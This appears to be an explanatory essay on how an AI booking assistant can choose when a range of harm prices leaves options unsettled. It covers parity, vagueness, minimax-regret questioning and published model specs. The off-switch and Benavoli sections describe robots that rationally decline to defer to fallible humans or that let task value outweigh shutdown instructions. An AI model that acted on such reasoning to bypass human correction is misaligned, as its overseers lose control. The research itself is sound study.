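Flipping a coin between equal options is reasonable because nobody is worse off whichever way it lands. The small-improvement test is evidence that an unsettled choice is not a tie, and the outcome may matter a great deal. If the right price is $50, booking Slow gives up $500, and if it is $150, booking Fast does $500 more harm than it is worth. So the usual reason for flipping a coin does not apply, though there might be another reason to flip one, such as speed or fairness.

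Another common tie-breaker is to choose whichever option comes with a small extra. That is right for equal options, but if the assistant used it for unsettled choices, a $10 lunch would decide the booking in favour of Fast, even though Fast with the lunch scores −490 at a harm price of $150. Sellers would soon learn to win such bookings by adding small extras.

The traveller has to go somehow, so the assistant must take some option, and Chang accepts that a pressing need to decide can justify an arbitrary pick. But an arbitrary pick doesn't settle which option is better. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang calls this unanswered question "resolutional remainder". If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, people can stipulate that he does, and nothing remains to be found out. But someone who stipulates that banking is a better career than interior design still doesn't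 know whether it is. An assistant that flips a coin and books Fast should therefore record a coin flip, not a finding that harm costs less than $100 per unit.

### Three readings of the range

What to do about an unsettled choice depends on why there is a range at all.

There may be one correct price that nobody knows. If a unit of harm is a disturbed night, for example, the right price might be what the people affected would accept as compensation, which a survey could estimate. More evidence would then settle the choice, and it only has to show whether the price is above or below $100. Suppose $50 and $150 are equally likely. Fast and Slow then both have an expected score of 0. If the assistant could learn the price first, it would book Fast at $50 for a score of 500 and Slow at $150 for a score of 0. The average is 250, so the information is worth up to $250.

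This reading weakens the small-improvement argument, which needs the claim that Fast with lunch is not better than Slow. Someone who doesn't know the price doesn't know whether that claim is true. The price might be exactly $100, in which case Fast and Slow are tied. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both knows everything relevant to which one tastes better to them, and may still find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not beat the coffee. That is convincing for taste, but a traveller can't judge with the same authority how bad the noise is for the neighbours.

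Alternatively, there may be no precise correct price. Even people with all the facts may find several trade-offs between quiet and money acceptable. At some point further research stops helping, and someone with the authority to choose a price has to choose one. That might be the city council for street noise, or the traveller for harm that affects only the traveller. Chang thinks that a person in such a position can create a reason for one option by committing to it. This account is attractive for choosing a career but less convincing for harm to others, because a traveller's commitment to a low price gives the neighbours no reason to accept it.

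An observer may not be able to tell these two readings apart. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) distinguishes a company that has too little survey data to know its customers' preferences from a person who can't compare some outcomes because they are unfamiliar. More data would help the company, but pressing the person to choose may only produce inconsistent answers.

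The range may also come from people who each have a definite price but disagree. If none of them has authority over the others, they need a fair procedure for combining their prices. Suppose five people set the price at $50, $90, $95, $150 and $150. The average is $107, which favours Slow. The median is $95, which favours Fast, and Fast would also win a vote by three to two. Averaging lets people gain influence by exaggerating, while the median ignores how far the other prices are from it. The group should agree on the procedure before anyone knows which trip it favours, and the people who bear the harm should take part.

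Real ranges often mix these sources. It helps to ask how much of the range would disappear if everyone had the same facts, and whether each person would still have a range of their own.

### Parity: a fourth way to compare

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, contrary to what most people assume. She calls such things "on a par". Her argument has three stages, starting with the small-improvement argument. The second stage is meant to show that some options can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. The third is meant to show that these are not just borderline cases of vague words such as "better".

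Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Talentlessi could be improved in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that any one of these steps could make him incomparable with Mozart. If none does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

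The argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies in the same way on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang suggested that this phrase might not be vague because comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees, but Elson argues that this defence fails.

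Chang also makes an exception that matters for price ranges. Suppose a rule counts one state of affairs as better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people's well-being is 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in the other, the rule can't rank the states. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first. This small change makes an incomparable pair comparable, so Chang's argument does not apply to rules like this.

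Requiring an option to win at every price is a rule of the same kind. If Fast is worth $501 to the traveller, the choice between Fast and Slow is unsettled, but if it is worth $499, Slow wins at every price. So an unsettled choice is not enough to show that two options are on a par. Parity is more plausible when the range describes one person's rough sense of a trade-off than when it combines the views of people who disagree.

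Comparing the options' ranges of scores does not help either. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) examines proposals to represent an option's value by an interval, and assumes that options with the same interval are equally good. But if the assistant measures harm relative to Mixed, Fast and Slow both have scores from $250 to $750, even though Fast is $500 ahead at a harm price of $50 and Slow is $500 ahead at $150.

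Chang rejects intervals for another reason. Apple, orange and pineapple juice might be on a par for taste, and a mixture of any two might be better than either alone but not better than the third. No arrangement of intervals that fits her other assumptions allows this for all three pairs.

### Vagueness: no sharp line between better and worse

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks no fourth relation is needed. Some shades of purple are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder, because "redder" is vague. He argues that "better" is vague in the same way. He uses a theory of vagueness on which a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise.

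A price range fits Broome's theory closely, because each price is one way of making "better overall" precise. Fast is definitely better than Fast-with-fee because it is better at every price, but it is neither definitely better than Slow nor definitely not better. At every price, Fast is better than Slow, worse than Slow, or equal to it. So on Broome's theory it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, even though it is not definite which. Someone who believes in parity would deny this. An assistant that only computes scores at each price therefore assumes Broome's view, whether or not its designers intended that.

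Broome also points out that these cases seem to come in degrees. If Fast were worth $1,400, it would beat Slow at every price below $140, but if it were worth $600, it would win only at prices below $60. Vagueness explains why the first version seems closer to being better. Broome thinks a gradual improvement would be harder to explain across a zone where Fast was definitely neither better than Slow, nor worse, nor equal.

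Broome used a "collapsing principle" in an earlier argument. Under this principle, if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* calls the principle "either false or empty". In an example that Broome discusses, Elson prefers holidays in large countries and cares about nothing else. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, so the principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning makes China definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample but thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

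Even if "better" is vague, some options could also fail to be comparable in the usual ways. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows how a formal model can include both vagueness and such options.

Chang's point about stipulation is the more serious objection for an assistant. If the harm price were only vague, a council could settle the question by stipulating $90. But even then, residents who wanted $130 would still have something to argue about. Defenders of vagueness could say that value terms, unlike other vague terms, are always open to dispute. Chang replies that if making the term precise does not settle the matter, vagueness is not what made it hard.

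### Choosing without a best option

Amartya Sen, whom Levi names among the defenders of maximality, distinguishes maximal options from optimal ones. An optimal option is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal one has no better alternative. Fast and Slow are both maximal over the price range, but neither is optimal. On Sen's view, a reasonable person can choose a maximal option without showing that it is the best.

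Suppose missing the trip would cost the traveller $2,000 and harm no one else. All four trips are better than that at every harm price in the range, so refusing to book until one proves best would be a clear mistake.

Chang's views suggest an objection. She holds that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If Fast and Slow are not comparable, the fact that no option is better than Fast gives the assistant no reason to prefer it to Slow. That seems right, but the assistant still has a reason to book one of them rather than book nothing.

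An unsettled choice does not make everything permissible. Fast-with-fee is still a mistake when Fast is available. The assistant also can't ignore cheap ways to reduce harm. Suppose a quieter vehicle for Fast costs the traveller $40 more and does one unit less harm. The quieter version scores higher at every harm price in the range, by $10 at the bottom and $110 at the top. The assistant may not know whether to book Fast or Slow, but if it books Fast, it should pay for the quieter vehicle. If the quieter vehicle cost $160 more, choosing it would be a mistake at every harm price in the range.

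Even when the range allows Fast, a commission from the seller is not a good reason for the assistant to choose it. Earlier choices can also limit later ones, as Chang argues in her 2005 paper. For example, someone who turns down Fast for Slow should not then exchange Slow for Fast-with-fee.

### Climate policies that nobody can rank

A wide range can leave much of climate policy unsettled. Baldwin (2018), in *Choosing in the Dark*, considers a set of plausible "beliefs" about how likely different outcomes are and a set of plausible "tastes", such as how much weight to give future people. One policy ranks above another only if it is better under every plausible combination of beliefs and tastes. Baldwin calls a policy "justifiable" if it is best under at least one combination.

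Under Baldwin's assumptions, any policy that is not justifiable is worse than some other policy under every combination. A poor compromise like Mixed is therefore ruled out, partly because policies, unlike the four trips, can vary continuously. Many very different policies remain. Baldwin declines to choose among them with a rule such as minimax regret, because selecting and applying one would itself be subjective.

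Plausible views differ widely. According to Baldwin, models of climate and the economy typically assumed that 4–5°C of warming would reduce output by 1–5%, a figure extrapolated from damage at much lower temperatures. Some leading experts considered it far too small. Experts' forecasts of technological change can differ by a factor of ten.

In an invented example, a strict policy costs $600 billion more than a lax one and avoids 10 billion more tonnes of emissions, so its break-even price is $60 per tonne. If plausible prices run from $20 to $400, the strict policy could be $400 billion worse or $3.4 trillion better. Adding $50 billion to its cost raises the break-even price only to $65, which is still within that range, so the choice remains unsettled. If the two policies had been tied, the added cost would have made the strict one worse, so by this small-improvement test they are not tied.

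Baldwin calls a choice "dismal" when a small change in policy has a large effect according to some plausible views, and those views differ greatly from others. The damage from further emissions fits this description once total emissions are moderately high. Another measure, "disagreement regret", is the loss, by one view's standards, from adopting the policy another view recommends. It is $500 for Fast and Slow, whichever end of the price range is used to judge the other's policy, and zero for a tie.

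## Deferring to the user

When the range of harm prices doesn't settle the choice between Fast and Slow, the assistant can leave the choice to a person, most obviously the traveller. This is called deferral. But answering a question takes up the traveller's time, and the cheap seats may be gone before the answer arrives. It helps to treat asking as another option, with these drawbacks counted against it.

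### When a question is worth its cost

In the 2000s the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues, working on preference elicitation, studied when software should stop asking people what they want. Their method starts with limits on a person's preferences instead of exact values. It then uses minimax regret to find the option whose largest possible regret within those limits is smallest. If that regret is small enough, the software recommends the option. Otherwise it asks a question, uses the answer to tighten the limits, and repeats the calculation. If the burden of answering a question is also counted, the software asks when the smallest achievable maximum regret exceeds that burden.

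The trigger for asking the user follows from treating asking as an option alongside the trips. Suppose a question costs c dollars and the answer always leads to the trip that is best at the right price. Asking is then c dollars worse than the best trip at every price, so its largest regret is c. It is the minimax-regret choice if every trip has a largest regret above c.

If the choice is between Fast and Slow, either could turn out to be $500 worse than the other, so any question that costs less than $500 is worth asking. If Mixed is also an option, that threshold drops to $350. For a choice one hundredth the size, where the faster option is worth $10 and does 0.1 units of harm, the smallest maximum regret is $5. An interruption may well cost that much, and if it does, the assistant should decide by itself.

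For two options whose break-even price λ* is inside a price range from L to U,

smallest maximum regret = h × min(λ* − L, U − λ*).

This is the extra harm h multiplied by the distance from the break-even price to the nearer end of the range. If Fast were worth $1,490, its break-even price with Slow would be $149 and the result would be 10 × $1 = $10. Maximality can't settle that choice, but an assistant whose questions cost $15 would book Fast without asking.

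The most useful question to ask the user is whether a unit of harm is worth more than the break-even price. Suppose Fast is worth $1,200, so that it breaks even with Slow at $120. Asking about $120 settles the choice whether the answer is yes or no. Asking about $100, the middle of the range, settles it only if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the range shrinks to $100–$150 and the smallest maximum regret is still $200.

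The trigger is based on the worst case, so it can prompt more questions than are worthwhile on average. If prices of $50 and $150 are equally likely, learning the price before choosing between Fast and Slow is worth $250 on average, half the maximum regret. For the small choice, it is worth $2.50. If each question costs $3, an assistant would ask about the small choice under the regret trigger, but not if it trusted those probabilities.

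Each question an assistant asks can make the user less careful about answering later ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. A traveller who has clicked "yes" forty times today probably won't think hard about the forty-first question, even if that one has $500 at stake.

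### The off-switch game

Early formal work on deferral was about whether an AI system would let a person overrule it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human. If it defers, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what that is. Games with this structure are called assistance games.

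Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +$500 or −$500 to the human. Acting at once averages zero, and so does doing nothing. Deferring averages $250, because the human blocks the action when it is bad. If U is the value of the action and doing nothing is worth zero, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the highest expected value the robot can get by deciding alone. So if answering takes no time or effort, deferring to such a human is never worse than deciding alone.

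This changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 99% chance of being worth $500 and a 1% chance of being worth −$500. Acting without asking earns $490 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge earns $495, but deferring to someone who errs 2% of the time earns $485. The robot then does better by acting alone, even though its goal is to serve the human.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

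*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a learning stage to the game. The human first sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of actions. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility function, then finds a new action that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the new action, keep the status quo, or defer to the human. In the paper's running example, a shop employee is about to refund a customer immediately, and the assistant might suggest having the product sent back for inspection first.

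Random noise makes the human fallible, both in the message and in the final choice. The chance that the human picks the new action x over the status quo o is

Φ((ν(x) − ν(o)) / (√2σ)),

where ν is the human's true utility, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1, the human picks the better option 76% of the time when it is better by one unit and 98% of the time when it is better by three. When should the robot defer?

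| | Robot is certain of the human's utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the robot's best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

A robot that is certain never gains by consulting a fallible human, because the human can only change a right answer into a wrong one. The robot therefore has reason to defer to such a person only when it is uncertain, and uncertainty alone is not enough, because the person may be less reliable than the robot's own estimate.

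The team also ran 1,000 simulations. Each drew a hidden utility function at random and generated 30 noisy preferences from it. The robot then estimated the function in four ways. One method produced only a best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, and the other three also estimated how uncertain the guess was. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty was far better than none. The robot never deferred when it had only a best guess, but it did defer with each of the other three methods. Those three differed little in their results, although they ranged from a quick approximation to a calculation that required much more computation.

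The single-guess result is more an illustration of the theorem than a test of it, since the simulated humans followed the same noise model as the proof. The result still applies to an assistant with one harm price. If that price is $99, the assistant books Fast every time and has no reason to ask, although it would have booked Slow at $101. A range of prices records the assistant's uncertainty, which gives it a reason to ask.

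Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for communication, proportional to message length. A robot that is certain now never defers, even to a human who never errs, because the tie in the table becomes a small loss. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected improvement is large enough to offset the penalty for the extra message. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise messages. That makes sense for keeping a powerful system under supervision, but for a $10 booking, ignoring the demands on the traveller's attention would produce too many questions.

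A business that charges by use may also profit from unnecessary exchanges. Under the paper's "corporate" strategy, the robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. If the human never errs and the robot knows the human's utility, the human will accept any improvement on the status quo, however small, so reaching the best option can take many rounds.

### What forced answers hide

The results so far assume that the human has a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human with two, which sometimes rank the options differently. If the questionnaire doesn't allow "I can't compare these", the human has to weigh the two utility functions against each other on the spot, and the weights may vary from day to day.

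As a simple version, suppose the traveller on the trip has two utility functions, the score at a harm price of $50 and the score at $150. A weighted average of the two is the score at some price in between. If the weights vary evenly around one half, the implied price varies around $100, so the traveller picks Fast about half the time and Slow otherwise. But the traveller always prefers Fast to Fast-with-fee, because both functions rank Fast higher.

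Someone with two utility functions who has to answer this way looks inconsistent. The paper proves that their answers resemble those of a person who has one utility function and makes random errors. These apparent errors are larger when the two functions favor opposite choices. A robot that mistakes them for unreliability, and is certain of its own estimate, will never defer, so it is most likely to overrule people who see both sides of a hard choice.

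The proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to learn several utility functions instead of one. If the human has several utility functions but never errs, then no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. But when the functions disagree, acting and doing nothing may also be undominated, and the theory gives no way to choose among the three. The authors expect that learning several functions will leave the robot more uncertain and so make it defer more often, but they don't prove this.

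The model also needs a default for when the human is asked and still can't compare the options, as does any assistant that accepts "I can't decide" as an answer. In the model, the human keeps the status quo unless the new action is better. A traveller with no booking, whose baseline is Slow, would get Slow, while one who already holds a Fast ticket would keep it. The price range is the same for both, so only their baselines explain the different results.

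Much of the feedback that companies use to train language models comes from forced choices between two responses. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start. Forced choices still carry some information, though. A traveller who picks Fast half the time when forced to choose probably has prices on both sides of $100. The mistake is to treat that variation as error and keep only the average.

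### Does the user have the right to set the price?

In these models, the human has authority over all the values at stake, because the robot's payoff is the human's utility. Harm to anyone else counts only as far as the human cares about it. An assistant that maximises B − λH has a different problem, because the traveller knows the benefit B better than anyone but doesn't bear the harm H.

The assistant can therefore start by asking about B, since the $1,000 benefit of Fast would in practice be an estimate. If the traveller says Fast is worth less than $500, Slow is better at every price in the range, and if they say it is worth more than $1,500, Fast is better at every price. Either answer settles the choice, so the traveller doesn't have to judge what a unit of harm to the neighbours is worth.

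The traveller may have a reason to exaggerate. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human does best by being honest in their game, since the robot uses the message only to serve the human. The proof does not apply to an assistant that also protects bystanders. A traveller who cares only about getting there quickly does best by claiming that Fast is worth $1,600, or that harm is worth only $50 per unit. Benavoli and colleagues accept that people may deceive an AI system when several people are involved, and leave that case to future work.

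There is a good case for letting the user choose the price anyway. If every price from $50 to $150 is defensible, a traveller who picks $50 has chosen reasonably. People already make such choices without an assistant. They drive when they could take the train, and nobody requires them to justify the noise. An assistant that overrode the traveller would be replacing the judgement of someone who can be held responsible with its own or its developer's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having models follow instructions within fixed limits. If models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

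However, self-interested users will choose the lowest price. They receive the whole benefit and bear none of the harm, so among the options that are best somewhere in the range, they want the one with the largest B. That option is always best at the bottom of the range. Letting users choose any price from $50 to $150 therefore has the same result as setting the price at $50, which is the best-case rule. Raising the bottom of the range from $50 to $101 would change the booking from Fast to Slow, but raising the top from $150 to $1,000 would change nothing, so the views of anyone who argued for $150 when the range was drawn up would have no effect.

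This also undermines the regret trigger, which relies on the answer leading to the best option at the right price. If the traveller picks Fast regardless and the right price is $150, asking falls short of the best option by $500 plus the cost of the question. The assistant would have done better to book Fast without asking. If half of all travellers set their own interest aside and answered correctly, the average shortfall at $150 would be $250 plus the cost of the question. So the value of asking depends on how much the answer reveals about the right price, which may be little even when a large sum is at stake.

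The argument from defensibility shows that nobody can fault one traveller for using $50 for a single trip. It doesn't show that $50 should apply to every trip, which is what happens when travellers with the same interest all choose the price. The traveller also has no special authority over the price of harm to the neighbours, whether the range comes from missing facts or from disagreement.

Some users will choose a higher price, perhaps because they live under a flight path. The same objection does not apply to them, because they give up their own benefit and nobody else is worse off. They could even choose $300, far above the range. This reasoning does not cover an employee spending the company's money. An assistant could therefore let users raise the price freely but not lower it below a level that someone else has set. Asking is clearly useful for users who want a higher price, since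 an assistant that booked Fast for everyone would give them a trip they don't want.

The question should also include the estimated harm. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a criticism by Garber and others that the theory's guarantees can fail when the human and the AI system hold different beliefs about the world. A traveller who agrees that harm is worth $150 per unit, but thinks Fast does only 2 units of it, will pick Fast because 1,000 − 300 is well above zero. If the assistant gives its estimate of 10 units, the traveller can change the choice or dispute the estimate.

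### Asking someone else

The business that deploys the assistant could set the price instead. An employer that books travel for its staff is well placed to do so, because it pays the fares, has a reputation to protect and can write one policy for everybody. An airline that deploys a booking assistant is in a worse position, because it earns more when people book Fast.

The company that trains the model could set one minimum harm price for every business that uses it, so that none could attract customers by pricing harm lower than its rivals do. But customers could still switch to another company's model, and the neighbours have no more say in the training company's decisions than in the traveller's.

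A public body such as a city council has a better claim to speak for people on both sides, because it can hear from travellers and residents and has to answer to voters. But it is far too slow to consult about one trip. If a hearing costs $50,000, the regret trigger justifies it only when more than 100 choices like the one between Fast and Slow depend on the result. It therefore makes sense to ask a council for a price, or a narrower range of prices, that assistants can reuse.

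Asking the neighbours has the same flaw as asking the traveller. They bear the harm and gain nothing from the faster journey, so they have a selfish reason to name the highest price they can. It is fairer to ask people who don't yet know which side they will be on. Someone who travels twice a month and lives near the station the rest of the time has a reason to take both sides seriously.

### Limiting what one person's answer can cost others

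Another approach is to let people state their preferences but limit how much harm those preferences can do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study an AI system whose decisions affect many people with different preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, such as cost or waiting time. They call the system's average effect on those features its "impact". Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these average effects, and the designer can look for the impact with the highest total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

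For the trip, such a limit might be a cap on harm instead of a price. Suppose the cap is 8 units per trip. This rules out Fast, and the traveller picks Mixed, which is worth $400, over Slow. So a cap on each trip can lead the traveller to choose an option that isn't best at any harm price. If the cap applies to the average over many trips, the traveller can do better by taking Fast on eight trips out of ten and Slow on the other two, for an average harm of 8 units and an average benefit of $800. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues allows blends like this because it measures a system's effect over all its decisions.

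A cap on average harm still puts a value on harm. Raising the cap from 8 units to 9 lets the traveller take Fast on nine trips out of ten and gain another $100 on average, so the last unit of permitted harm is worth $100 to the traveller, the same as the break-even price. A designer who can't defend a price may find it just as hard to defend a cap of 8 units over 7. But a cap guarantees the neighbours that their average losses won't exceed a known amount, however low a price the traveller would have preferred.

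The paper also treats misreporting as a harm to third parties, since someone who exaggerates to steer a shared system makes it worse for everyone else. It looks for procedures in which nobody gains by lying. In every such procedure, each person in effect picks from a menu that depends only on what the others reported. One such procedure is to vote on each decision and count only which side each person supports. Someone voting on whether the harm is worth more than $100 gains nothing by claiming it is worth $10,000.

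But a procedure that rewards honesty need not be fair. A traveller who always decides has no reason to lie, but the neighbours have no protection. A simple majority vote has the opposite problem, because twenty neighbours will outvote one traveller even when the trip is an emergency. The bounds on harm are meant to address such problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their procedures with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In those cases it is at least clear whose preferences to collect, whereas a booking assistant may not know who lives along the route.

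### What developers' published rules require

The 2025 edition of the Model Spec has an example much like the trip, in which a user asks for a business trip to London with flights, a hotel and ground transport. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to do, including a total budget of $4,000 and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. OpenAI calls the resulting agreement a "scope of autonomy". It covers which side effects are acceptable, how to trade them off, and when the assistant must stop and ask. The agreement should resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals without unnecessary questions, which is close to the regret trigger without the arithmetic. One question at the start can also cover several bookings.

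Under the same edition, the assistant should prefer approaches that disrupt both users and "non-users" as little as possible. If the right trade-off between side effects, cost, speed and quality is still unclear, it should make reasonable assumptions that are acceptable "across plausible scenarios". That wording doesn't determine which option to choose for the trip. Slow is the least disruptive to other people, but it falls $500 short of the best option if the right price is $50. Someone who takes "acceptable" to mean never far short of the best option would choose Mixed, which is also the minimax regret choice.

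The 2025 edition also has the assistant assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and the general flourishing of humanity. In the score, this suggests a harm price above zero, based on the user's presumed values. However, the assistant must not enforce morality. It could suggest Slow, but the rule does not allow it to secretly book Slow for someone who asked for Fast.

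OpenAI replaced the text on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition is built around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values could cover the traveller's neighbours.

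The new edition also gives users more authority over side effects. In the 2025 text, the principle on controlling them was at "root" level, which neither users nor businesses could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now at user level, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. OpenAI earlier said that users and businesses can override user-level principles by explicit instruction. If that still holds, a traveller who says "book the fastest trip, whatever the noise" has more control over the result than before, within the remaining firm safety limits. This suits side effects that fall on the user, such as deleted files or money spent, but it is harder to justify when the harm falls on people who gave no instruction.

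Infobae also describes an example of an approach that takes less of the user's time than a question. When helping someone compare job offers, the model may rely on a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. A booking assistant could likewise reserve a refundable seat, say which harm price it used, and give the traveller until the evening to object, so the traveller only has to reply if the assumption is wrong. This works less well for non-refundable tickets, and the message still goes only to the traveller, not to the neighbours.

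How the rules apply to hard cases is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar in practice to the old one and complains that in many of its new examples, several considerations support the same answer. Such examples give little guidance when considerations conflict, as they do in an unsettled choice.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more direct about third parties. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but does not break the safety codes that protect other people. It lists things to weigh, including how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. It also tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. It does not set a rate at which a user's benefit offsets harm to others. The contractor comparison works best where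 a code exists, and most neighbourhoods have no code for how much noise a traveller may cause to save two hours.

For some harms, neither company wants a price. OpenAI's root-level rules, for example, forbid help with weapons of mass destruction however much a user would gain. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this kind of priority for shutdown instructions. If obeying the instruction only adds a fixed bonus to a robot's score, the value of enough unfinished tasks can outweigh it. An infinite bonus also fails, because every obedient action then scores infinity and the robot can't tell good work from bad. They propose comparing actions on obedience first and using the value of the task only to break ties.

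That works for shutdown because the instruction is clear. The same ordering would, if applied to ordinary harm, rule out any trip that did slightly more harm than another, whatever the benefit. In the paper's example, a robot that puts "do not kill" first can't drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Noise, delay and pollution need a trade-off, so someone still has to decide who sets the rate.

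Published rules also describe intended behaviour, which may differ from what assistants do. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models against an earlier edition with 596 prompts and found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded all the answers, including its own. The public prompts are short text conversations and leave out agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions such as making bookings. OpenAI tests those internally, so the published scores don't show how often its assistants ask before they spend a user's money or disturb the neighbours.

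## Applying a default, once or across many choices

A default is a rule fixed in advance that picks one option when the range leaves the choice unsettled. An assistant needs one for choices too small to ask about and for users who say they can't decide. When a single trip is unsettled, nobody who accepts the range can call either Fast or Slow a mistake, but deciding many such choices without a fixed rule wastes money.

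Suppose that on Monday the assistant can avoid one unit of harm by spending $140 of the user's money, and does so. On Tuesday it can avoid another unit for $60, and declines. The first choice is right if the harm price is above $140, and the second is right if it is below $60. The range from $50 to $150 includes prices of both kinds, so it allows each choice on its own. But if the assistant had declined on Monday and paid on Tuesday, it would have avoided just as much harm for $80 less.

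| Plan for both days | Cost to the user | Harm avoided | Best at prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on neither day | $0 | 0 | below $60 |
| Pay $60 only | $60 | 1 unit | $60 to $140 |
| Pay $140 only | $140 | 1 unit | never |
| Pay on both days | $200 | 2 units | above $140 |

If the assistant chose among these four plans at the start, even maximality would remove the third. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, point out that no E-admissible plan can contain a step that fails E-admissibility. The assistant can therefore discard such steps one at a time, but the remaining steps can still form a bad plan.

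Economists call the remedy the principle of equal marginal cost. A given reduction in harm costs least when the last unit avoided costs the same everywhere. If one unit costs $140 to avoid and another would cost $60, avoiding the second instead of the first saves $80 for the same reduction in harm. Pigou's tax has this effect without anyone comparing factories, because each factory cuts its smoke until the next cut would cost more than the tax. An assistant gets the same result by applying a single harm price to all its choices.

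The saving depends on the two units of harm being interchangeable. Switching from Monday to Tuesday moves the harm from one group of people to another, and the people near Monday's route may object even if the total stays the same. The argument is strongest when the same people bear the harm on both days.

### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a similar pair of choices to argue that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Let H be a claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

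The bets arrive one after the other. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so a person with one exact probability will take at least one of them. But if the person's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks optional, and a rule such as E-admissibility seems to let the person refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that if they knew both bets were coming, cared only about money and did not change their mind about H in between.

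Monday and Tuesday have the same structure. By paying $140, the assistant declined to save that money by accepting one unit of harm. It then declined to spend $60 to avoid a unit of harm.

| Offer | Gain in score at λ = 50 | Gain in score at λ = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Save $140, cause one unit of harm | 90 | −10 |
| Spend $60, avoid one unit of harm | −10 | 90 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Either offer could be a mistake by itself, but accepting both gains $80 at every price. The argument therefore holds even if no one ever discovers a right price.

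Elga looks for a rule that would forbid refusing both bets but allow a person to refuse Bet B if it were the only bet offered. Under one candidate, a person's actions narrow their range of probabilities. Someone who refuses Bet A would then put the probability of H between 60% and 80%, and so would accept Bet B. Elga objects that this person has learned nothing about H and so shouldn't become more confident of it, just as putting on a rain poncho shouldn't make someone more confident of rain.

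That objection carries over if the harm price is an unknown fact, such as the compensation that residents would accept. It is weaker if someone with the authority to set the price is choosing it rather than estimating it. But narrowing the range would give the first choice far too much influence. An assistant that began by paying $140 to avoid a unit of harm would have to accept every later chance to do so for less, while an identical assistant that began by refusing to pay $60 would have to refuse every later chance that cost more. Each would be consistent on its own, but using both would bring back the waste.

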